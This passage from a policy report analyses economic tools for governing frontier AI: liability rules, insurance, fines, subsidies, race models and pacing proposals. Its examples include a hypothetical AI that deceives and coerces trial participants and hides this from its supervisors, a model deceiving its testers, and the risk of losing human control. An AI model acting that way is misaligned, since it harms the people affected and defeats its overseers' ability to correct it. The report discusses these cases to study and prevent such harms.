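| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would choose the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic one, at $60 million. Under negligence, if the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer buys it for $50 million and owes nothing. If the court demands the comprehensive programme, the developer is still better off choosing the basic one and risking ruin, because $60 million is less than $200 million. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence significantly encourages developers to adopt either of the safer programmes, but on these figures it leads the developer to choose the comprehensive one only if the developer has assets above $30 billion. Strict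 liability would do the same if those assets were above $37.5 billion.

Whether strict liability or negligence works better also depends on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell's model treats care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as most safety testing does. There is therefore no general theoretical answer about which rule works better for companies close to insolvency, but neither works well for a company whose assets are tiny compared with the harm.

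### Why theory combines rules with liability

Liability requires less of officials than regulation does, but it fails when victims do not sue or injurers cannot pay. Those failures matter more as the possible harm grows. Shavell (1984) concludes in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should be regulated directly.

Regulation and liability can also correct each other's errors. Suppose two developers look the same to a regulator, but one's model needs $100 million of testing and the other's needs $300 million. With rules alone, the regulator might require $200 million from both, which wastes money on the first model and leaves the second under-tested. If the developers are also liable for harm, the regulator can set the minimum closer to $100 million, because the second developer knows its own risk and will do more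 testing to avoid paying damages. This is why using both is better in Shavell's formal model. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar result in 1990 for companies unsure how much care a court will demand. Regulation can correct the mistakes this uncertainty causes, and the minimum standard should be lower than it would be without liability.

A low minimum standard is safe only if the threat of liability leads companies to take the remaining care that is needed, and it cannot do so when the potential harm far exceeds a company's assets. The theory therefore supports modest rules backed by liability for ordinary AI accidents, but for catastrophic ones the rules must come much closer to requiring the full amount of care.

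### Weil's case for charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead for relying mainly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Weil argues that a tax suits carbon dioxide because scientists can estimate the damage from each tonne, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to estimate how much one decision in a laboratory adds to the overall risk, but victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system. Strict liability would also push developers to look for new safety methods, whereas a negligence rule would require only established ones.

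Weil proposes using punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, to make developers pay for the risk of harms too large for any company to cover. They would apply in cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million, so the developer would pay the full $2 billion even though the catastrophe did not happen.

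Under Becker's condition, that sum is enough only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, but larger awards bring back the problem of companies being unable to pay.

American law is also an obstacle, because courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they resist awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. Weil believes that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan asked how jurors could put a number on a disaster that never occurred. Weil replied that both sides would call experts, that the manner of the failure would itself be evidence, and that inaccurate awards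 were acceptable as long as they were not biased in one direction. This is a fair answer to random error, since a developer responds to the average award it expects, but it is less convincing if jurors consistently underrate dangers they have never seen.

Weil is open about where the scheme would fail:

- Some catastrophes may come without any smaller accident first, and then there is no case in which to award the damages.
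- The cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones.
- Some harms are too diffuse or too remote for a lawsuit. If one company publishes technical details that help its rivals catch up, and a market leader cuts corners in response, no court will hold the first company responsible for the leader's accident.
- A developer with few assets in the victims' country can ignore the judgment, unless a treaty makes courts enforce each other's awards.
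- Governments are often immune from suit, and Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, doubts that damages would sway officials even without immunity.

Chen and Hua model the second of these weaknesses in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. They study products such as self-driving vehicles, which can cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve outcomes, even if it reduces research, because it discourages giving the AI too much autonomy. It can lead to the best result when research reduces AI's risks in general. When research has to target the extreme risk specifically, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulation limiting that risk can do better. Whether policymakers can rely mainly on near-miss damages therefore depends on whether the work that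 stops an AI system from cheating in a clinical trial would also stop it from doing something far worse.

### What liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it doesn't account for AI's positive externalities. Suppose a model brings total benefits of $5 billion, of which its developer earns $1 billion, and an expected harm of $2 billion. Releasing it is worth $3 billion to society, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion and cancel the release. A careful developer under a negligence rule would release the model. The distortion could also affect smaller decisions. A company might sell chatbots to equally profitable business customers instead of the public, where some users are mentally ill, or it might stop its model from suggesting diagnoses that are plausible but sometimes wrong.

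Weil would deal with this by subsidizing the benefits instead of excusing the harms. In the example, a subsidy of more than $1 billion would allow the release to go ahead. This is sound in principle, but government officials would have to identify and measure the benefits, and liability was attractive partly because it required so little of them.

Negligence can err in the other direction. If the same model brought only $1.5 billion of total benefits, its careful developer would still release it and society would lose $500 million. To prevent this, a court would have to find the release itself unreasonable, and Weil doubts that courts would do so. When the driver of a heavy car hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but never whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already hold drug companies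 negligent for selling a medicine that is too harmful for anyone to use. Selling drugs is a better comparison than driving, but courts have not yet settled how they will treat frontier models.

Victims must also prove what caused their injury. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, promotes a model law on strict liability partly because evidence about design, training and safety decisions is held by the companies. Strict liability would free victims from having to show that the developer was careless, but they would still have to show that its model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this requirement exposes a company to less liability if it chooses the riskier form of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, which may show that a hacker used it. If the company publishes the model for download instead, victims may never be able to prove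 which model the hacker used. Under negligence, the chance that a jury will condemn a reckless publication partly offsets this advantage.

Liability can also discourage a company from learning about its products. A test that reveals a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence of causation and shows that the company knew, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that has already caused more damage than it can pay for may also take bigger risks while the case is pending, in the hope of earning enough to survive. In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but by 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, considered regulation in advance urgently necessary.

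### Compulsory insurance

A company that cannot pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. For the developer worth $100 billion with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion. Ninety-nine per cent of that would pay for losses that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims. In Shavell's model, such companies buy too little cover or none.

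If the law made insurance compulsory, the premium would work much like a corrective tax paid in advance. The $1 billion safeguard that halves the risk would now save $5 billion in premiums, so the developer would buy it. The premium would also influence developers too optimistic to fear a lawsuit. Weil suggests insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model.

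This works only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Shavell observes that an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators. Where the insurer cannot check, insurance makes the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. An AI insurer could verify that a developer keeps its models on secure servers, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's safety tests were thorough.

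Insurance money is also limited. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, a thousandth of the $10 trillion harm in the example. An insurer with $50 billion is itself judgment-proof against a claim that large, so it has no financial reason to charge for the part it could never pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but not catastrophes. That coverage may shrink if insurers succeed in excluding AI from their policies.

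Several proposals would raise more money to cover catastrophic losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a non-profit insurer that frontier developers would jointly own and use to insure one another. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, as does AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. This would give each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but it would also make careful companies pay for damage caused by careless ones. Even together, five developers worth $100 billion each could cover only 5% of a $10 trillion loss.

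Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure these risks and require developers to buy the coverage. Developers' fees would depend on the risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers' own. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would encourage honesty by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The fee is effectively a corrective tax. The scoring method may get experts to report their sincere beliefs, but those beliefs could still be wrong.

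Scholars also disagree over whether to cap a developer's liability. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* states a preference for strict but capped liability for a narrow set of catastrophes. Weil opposes caps like those American law gives nuclear operators, because they leave the public to bear the worst outcomes. Weil's argument is the stronger one if the aim is to prevent accidents, but not if it is to compensate victims. For ordinary accidents, Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly raise what potential victims pay for insurance against injury, leaving them worse off unless the gain in safety outweighed the increase.

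### Fines and subsidies

Governments can also pay companies to be safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares the two approaches in a model of one AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. Accidents, such as the chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, cost the agencies money. The agencies and the provider can both pay for extra safety training.

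In the simplest case, where doubling the safety data halves the accident costs and the agencies do some of the training themselves, the amount of safety data they end up with is proportional to

√(b / λ),

where b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce and λ is the price of each piece of data. A government can raise b by fining companies for accidents, or lower λ with a subsidy. Making b four times as large doubles the amount of safety data, and so does cutting λ to a quarter. The effects on profit are opposite. Fines and compulsory audits reduce it, which may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market, while subsidies raise both safety and profit at the public's expense.

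Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it cannot collect in fees the full value of making every agency's chatbot safer. That is an argument for subsidising the provider in particular, and Tsoy suggests recovering part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

The model supports the objection that strict rules can slow adoption, but it does not show that slower adoption would be a net loss. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement with sufficiently large fines, so the difficulties with detection and bankruptcy do not arise in the model.

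### Lower penalties for companies that confess

Detection becomes easier if violators report themselves, as the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994. In the first example, a violator faced a 20% chance of a $2.5 billion fine, or $500 million on average. If the authority charges companies that come forward slightly less than $500 million, a violator will prefer to confess. Deterrence stays about the same, and the authority saves the cost of an investigation. But a charge of $100 million would be too low, because a company could skip the test, gain $500 million, confess and keep $400 million.

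For AI, the information from self-reporting may be worth more than the savings in enforcement costs. If a company promptly reported that a model had deceived its testers, other developers could look for the same fault, so an authority might accept slightly weaker deterrence to get such reports. Larger penalty reductions are easier to justify for violations that a company discovers by accident, since it did not plan them with the reduction in mind.

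A lower fine does not protect a company from private lawsuits, however, and its confession would help the plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer is found liable for a harm it failed to discover or disclose, or when it had not employed independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would fully overcome the incentive to stay ignorant, and wants outsiders to have legal power to check developers' work before any harm occurs. Such checks would also make confession more attractive. If they raised the chance of punishment from 20% to 60%, the largest reduced fine a violator would accept would rise from $500 million to $1.5 billion.

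## Models of competing developers and of limits on speed

Competition makes safety more expensive, because a developer that spends time on tests may lose to a rival that does not. Suppose two developers are close to finishing similar products, and the first to release will earn $20 billion. If both test thoroughly, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected earnings are $10 billion. If only one skips the tests, it is sure to win but expects accidents to cost it $3 billion, leaving it with $17 billion and its rival with nothing. If both skip them, each expects $7 billion.

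Each developer gains $7 billion by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both tested than if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Becker's condition for an effective fine, the gain from breaking a rule includes the value of beating a rival, so the expected fine here must exceed $7 billion even if the tests cost almost nothing. A fine that applies to only one of the two developers achieves little, because that developer tests and earns nothing while the other releases an untested product.

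### The race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) extends this choice over many rounds. Two developers race to complete W steps. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps. They share an income b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The probability of this is p if it was unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it was unsafe in only some.

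The table shows average earnings per round, using the simplified payoffs in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. The prize is 10,000, the race is 100 steps long, b is 4, c is 1, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and p is 60%.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | B/2W + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
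| An unsafe developer earns | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 61 | (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) = 30.8 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, even though an unsafe winner is more likely than not to lose everything. Other levels of risk give other outcomes. When the prize is large enough to swamp the income from each round, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues do not assume that developers calculate the best strategy. They simulate a population of 100 that tend to copy whoever earns more. Safety spreads if it pays better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

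p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the boundaries are disaster probabilities of 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that developers choose safety without being told to. The dilemma region lies between 33% and 78%, where developers would be better off if all were safe but drift into unsafe conduct. Below 33%, developers do best by hurrying, which is what they do. In this model, regulation is needed only in the dilemma region. In the upper part of that region, above about 67%, safety is the best reply to a safe rival, so convincing developers that the others will be careful would be enough.

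These regions hold for more than two developers, and also if a disaster harms the other developers. They change in a very long race, where income from each round matters more than a distant prize. Safe developers then tend to prevail, and Han and colleagues find cases where a government should encourage more risk-taking.

The model's weak point is that it measures welfare by the developers' own average earnings, which leaves out harm to everybody else, the main reason for regulating AI. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the value of the prize, the lower boundary, below which hurrying is best, would fall from p = 33% to p = 3.3%.

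### Punishments, rewards and promises

In the 2020 version of the game, a safe developer can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but the punisher also loses some speed. A punishment strong enough to halt the race makes safety prevail throughout the dilemma region. But when punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses unsafe development in the low-risk region, where hurrying brings the benefits sooner at little risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

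Rewards avoid that problem. A safe developer rewards other safe developers by helping them go faster, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. If the help adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, developers that give it can compete successfully with unsafe ones when the risk is above 67%, rather than above 78%. In the dilemma region, though, rewards usually reduce unsafe conduct less than punishment does. Developers that accept help without giving any also do better than the givers, so a government would probably have to pay for the rewards.

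Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and punishment when it is known to be high. This advice makes sense if slowing a harmless race is about as bad as permitting a dangerous one. But if a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the race, permitting a dangerous race is much worse, and not knowing the level of risk is no reason to prefer rewards.

A third approach lets developers decide whether to bind themselves. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers can promise to act safely before the race starts, and only those that break the promise are sanctioned. Many developers willing to promise will act safely only if their rival promises too, so a developer that refuses cannot exploit their caution. Unsafe conduct becomes rarer in the dilemma region, and low-risk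 races stay fast because developers that never promised go unpunished. The results are similar whether a rival or a public institution imposes the sanction. If the sanction is weak, some developers promise and then cheat.

Governments also have to detect companies that break safety rules. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that a government licenses and that AI companies must hire. Paying these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail. Suppose a regulator must spend $1 million per company to acquire the skills to catch unsafe ones. If it does, the companies notice and comply, so it earns no bounty. It therefore saves the money, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

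Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator except those it catches missing unsafe conduct. A good regulator then earns money even when every company behaves safely, and in the example any payment above $1 million makes the skills worth acquiring. If the government discovers only half of the missed cases, the payment must exceed $2 million, so the government still needs its own experts. Unless the harm to outsiders is large, Bova and colleagues also warn against paying too generously, because regulators would then slow down low-risk development.

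### How the number of companies matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays completion. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

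When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. This can be rational because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a company $50 billion and its rivals are creating a 20% risk of one. The company expects to lose $10 billion if it stays out. Joining raises the risk to 22% but gives it a one in four chance of a $40 billion prize if no catastrophe happens. Its expected loss is then $3.2 billion, so it joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school, Bueno de Mesquita says this may explain why AI companies ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them.

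The critical number matters for taxes on computing. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward, but in a race with few companies it can also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of the extra on safety. In that case, a tax that made compute scarcer would increase the danger. Above the critical number, more resources increase the risk, so such a tax would reduce it. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, since the answer depends on the value of winning and on how much spending improves safety.

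Several other policies improve welfare under some conditions. Mergers reduce the number of racers, though they also reduce the ordinary competition that benefits customers. A cautious public project can lead private companies to be more careful. A company that credibly commits to going slowly can have the same effect, because its rivals feel less need to hurry.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

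In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of AI systems above a given level of capability, and a California bill would legislate it. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options for pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

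| Option | Example of the rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers for the time being | Leaves no compute for safety research |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models for research | Companies may use only models at least nine months old to help develop AI | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
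| Limit on risk | No company may add more than a 1% existential risk per month | Depends on assessors' judgment, which companies will try to influence |

The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from passing off ordinary development as safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety work to avoid revealing them, so Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a share of about 5% and allowing some exceptions.

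They think the fourth option would be best if a government could implement it well, because it rewards any measure that reduces danger, including safer but less efficient designs. Even so, a 1% monthly limit is extremely lax by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Lifland and colleagues list taxes and subsidies as other ways to influence the same quantities, but do not develop them.

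### One cautious company and a rule for all

The economist Li Gan has built several models using the AI Futures Project's numbers. The models cover a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts at almost all mental work. In them, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses a race between three companies through this period. Each decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only part of the added danger. In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to get through the period, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months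 and reduce the risk to 4.1%.

The 18 months is an input to Gan's model. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then calculated how strongly they must want to win for that to be their best choice. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes it their best choice.

A corrective tax would make each company take into account all the danger it adds, but the companies would still compete for the market. Gan's figures imply that the tax would close roughly 60% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or about 80% if full speed carried a 25% risk. This counts only losses to the companies themselves, so a tax that also counted harm to the public would be larger and slow them further.

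If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single company's commitment, but Gan finds that rivals' response depends on how the companies divide the prize. On either account, one company's caution is a poor substitute for a rule that binds them all. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed and lacks the penalties that make promises work in the 2021 race game. Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

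### A monthly ceiling with a deadline

A government might promise both to never let risk exceed a certain level and to keep the country from falling too far behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out whether it could keep both promises. The ceiling is a monthly risk of about 4.8% for three companies together, or 1.6% each. The deadline allows every stage of development to arrive up to 12 months late, so the takeoff period may last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months.

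Without any safety research, merely running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of all later models by the same proportion. A reduction by a factor of 57 requires the danger to halve about 5.8 times. If companies devoted all their compute to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take

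5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.

That fits within the 30 months only if safety research produces at least 57% as much protection per month as Gan assumes. Below that, no schedule could satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline. A real schedule also needs compute for development, so the actual minimum is higher.

Gan then constructs a schedule that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The companies spend the first year using all their compute for safety research, then follow their original development path a year late. Their compute quadruples in that year, so the same development work takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest still goes to safety. At the 69% level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

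Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is only that small, despite customers receiving nothing for the first 30 months, because services are worth far more at the end of the period, when models are better and compute is more plentiful. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start is enough, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of it over the first two.

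These inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project chose the 18 months, the 75% risk and the 12-month deadline for a worked example. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan's figure, 8.3% of all later danger, comes from that example's guess that strict risk limits would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 8% therefore follows from one group's opinions and is not a forecast. Other estimates of the risk are much lower, including those in the surveys of AI researchers and the 25% that Gan cites from the forecasting group Samotsvety.

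A monthly ceiling on risk can also leave the total risk high. If the companies stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The total risk in Gan's schedule is low because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time. Limiting the total risk over the whole period would be a more direct safeguard.

### Fixed shares of compute for safety

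A ceiling fixes the level of danger, but the length of the delay then depends on how productive safety research is. If the research is half as productive as assumed, enforcing the ceiling by slowing development causes a delay of 25 months, and at a quarter of the assumed productivity the delay is 52 months. Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety research makes the dates predictable, but the risk then depends on how well the research works. As in Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities, the regulator has to choose whether to leave the delay or the risk uncertain.

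In Gan's model, slowing development would increase the danger if safety research achieved nothing, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous system. In that case, the minimum shares in the AI Futures Project's second option would add 5.4 percentage points to the risk, and the restriction to older models would add 16.8.

Companies can do safety research without delaying new models by taking the compute from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that this could cut the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under the more optimistic assumption. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. Companies should use the compute for safety early, when the knowledge can protect the most later models and customers lose least. In the model of three racing companies, requiring each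 to devote 25% of its compute to safety has a similar effect, lowering the risk from 75% to 53.6%. This agreement is weak evidence, because both results rely on the same equations for danger and safety.

Compute for safety work should sometimes come from capability research as well as from serving customers. This depends on what happens to the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period. If companies can immediately use it to serve customers, delay loses a lot of value, and the compute for safety work should come from serving customers. If they cannot, delay loses less, and capability research should contribute too.

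These results assume that authorities can check how companies use their compute. They weaken the objection that safety rules slow beneficial development, because taking the compute reserved for safety from customer services reduces those services now without delaying better models.

### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying at an event, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. This is a prisoner's dilemma between countries, and there is no government above them to fine a country that refuses to slow down.

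Lifland and colleagues reply that the United States has some time to spare. They estimate that it leads China in capability by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. China would have less to copy during such a pause, because much of its progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

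Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into equations. The follower advances through its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first and less as the gap narrows, so a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan chose the equations' values to match the six-month lag and the one-year catch-up, so the result doesn't confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate, and the 81% follows from those two guesses. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

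Theft complicates the comparison. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined government. If a developer races to a very powerful model, China may therefore steal it soon afterwards, while a developer that slows down and improves its security could end up with a longer lead. Anthropic argues that distillation and the evasion of export controls have kept China close, and that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that is right, better security and export enforcement would allow more time for safety work.

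In Gan's model, when the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling and a restriction to older models both lower the leader's risk but raise the risk for the world. They cause most of their delay late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up to the leader and have very capable and dangerous systems of its own. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. The increase in world risk is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's preferred option, and for the low risk in Gan's schedule, which leaves out danger from the rival's systems.

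An agreement to pause together would remove the need to stay ahead, but Gan finds that it becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can overtake the other more quickly, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project's international plan calls for a five-year pause.

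*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether winning the race would be so valuable. A country that builds AGI first and controls it would still face other dangers, such as deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Racing leaves less time to prepare for these dangers.

The objection about losing the lead is strong against a long pause by one country, which would use up even an optimistic estimate of that lead. It is much weaker against shifting a share of resources from serving customers to safety, which causes no delay, or against a few months of extra testing. Neither would be worthwhile if the lead were only a few weeks, and none of these models measures the lead.

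### What models can establish

None of these models reproduces the recorded behaviour of AI companies, so their agreement is better evidence that they share assumptions than that those assumptions are true.

Gan tested which conclusions hold under different assumptions by trying ten versions of how safety research might work. Minimum shares of compute lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points, as did an early pause devoted to safety research, by 21 to 68 points. A monthly ceiling lowered the risk by as much as 74 points in one version but raised it by as much as 24 in another. On this evidence, starting safety research early is a safer choice than relying on a slowdown near the end, although all ten versions assume that early knowledge helps to some extent with later models.

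## Trials and case records of fines, inspections and liability

Models of an AI race rest on assumptions about how developers would respond to a penalty, whereas field trials measure how people and companies do respond. A trial's results are most useful for AI policy when the reason the penalty worked or failed would also apply to a very rich company.

### Small fines at day-care centres

The day-care study in Haifa is the best-known evidence that a fine can backfire. The fine for collecting a child late was less than 1% of the monthly fee, and about what a babysitter charged for half an hour. The fine for driving through a red light was 100 times as large. Staff already wrote down the names of late parents, so a low chance of getting caught cannot explain why lateness increased. Parents learned about the consequences of lateness from the fine, but Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that it may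 also have changed a social norm. Parents may have seen the teachers' extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and after the fine as a service they could buy.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the trial at ten centres over 18 weeks, with the same fine at six. Lateness rose again, and rose further after the fine ended. This time the study had records for each family, and the increase was larger among those that had often been late before.

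A French town got the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studies Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected its staff. There was no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed to the fall, and nobody can tell which feature of the scheme mattered most.

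*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, asked people recruited online how they would behave in a similar situation. They predicted less lateness from themselves when there was a fine. This is weak evidence against the Haifa result, because people may not do what they predict in a survey.

A developer's lawyers and executives already weigh gains and losses when deciding on a release, so a fine is less likely to displace a social norm among them. The French scheme is the more useful model because it made clear that there could be worse consequences than having to pay. Its closest equivalent for AI would be a fine that rises with revenue and the length of the violation, backed by the power to stop sales.

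### Inspections and the chance of detection

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Levine (2012) described a study with two colleagues that compared 409 inspected companies with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the improvement seemed to last for at least five years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each random inspection by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a similar reduction of 9%.

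The inspections did not visibly harm the Californian companies. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The inspected companies' sales hardly changed on average, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a moderate loss is possible. These results are some evidence against the objection that enforcement slows useful activity. They are weaker evidence about AI rules that would delay a release, because the inspectors checked working conditions and did not decide whether a product could go on sale.

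Levine took the injury figures from insurance claims because inspections can change how carefully companies keep their own records. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the reported injury rates of very large manufacturers more than doubled. A rise in reported AI incidents after a new law might likewise reflect better reporting rather than more danger.

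Members of OSHA's voluntary safety programme have far fewer injuries than their industry's average, but they must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay. Levine points out that their good record therefore does not show that membership made them safer. Similarly, if AI developers that volunteer for strict commitments have good safety records, the commitments may not be the reason.

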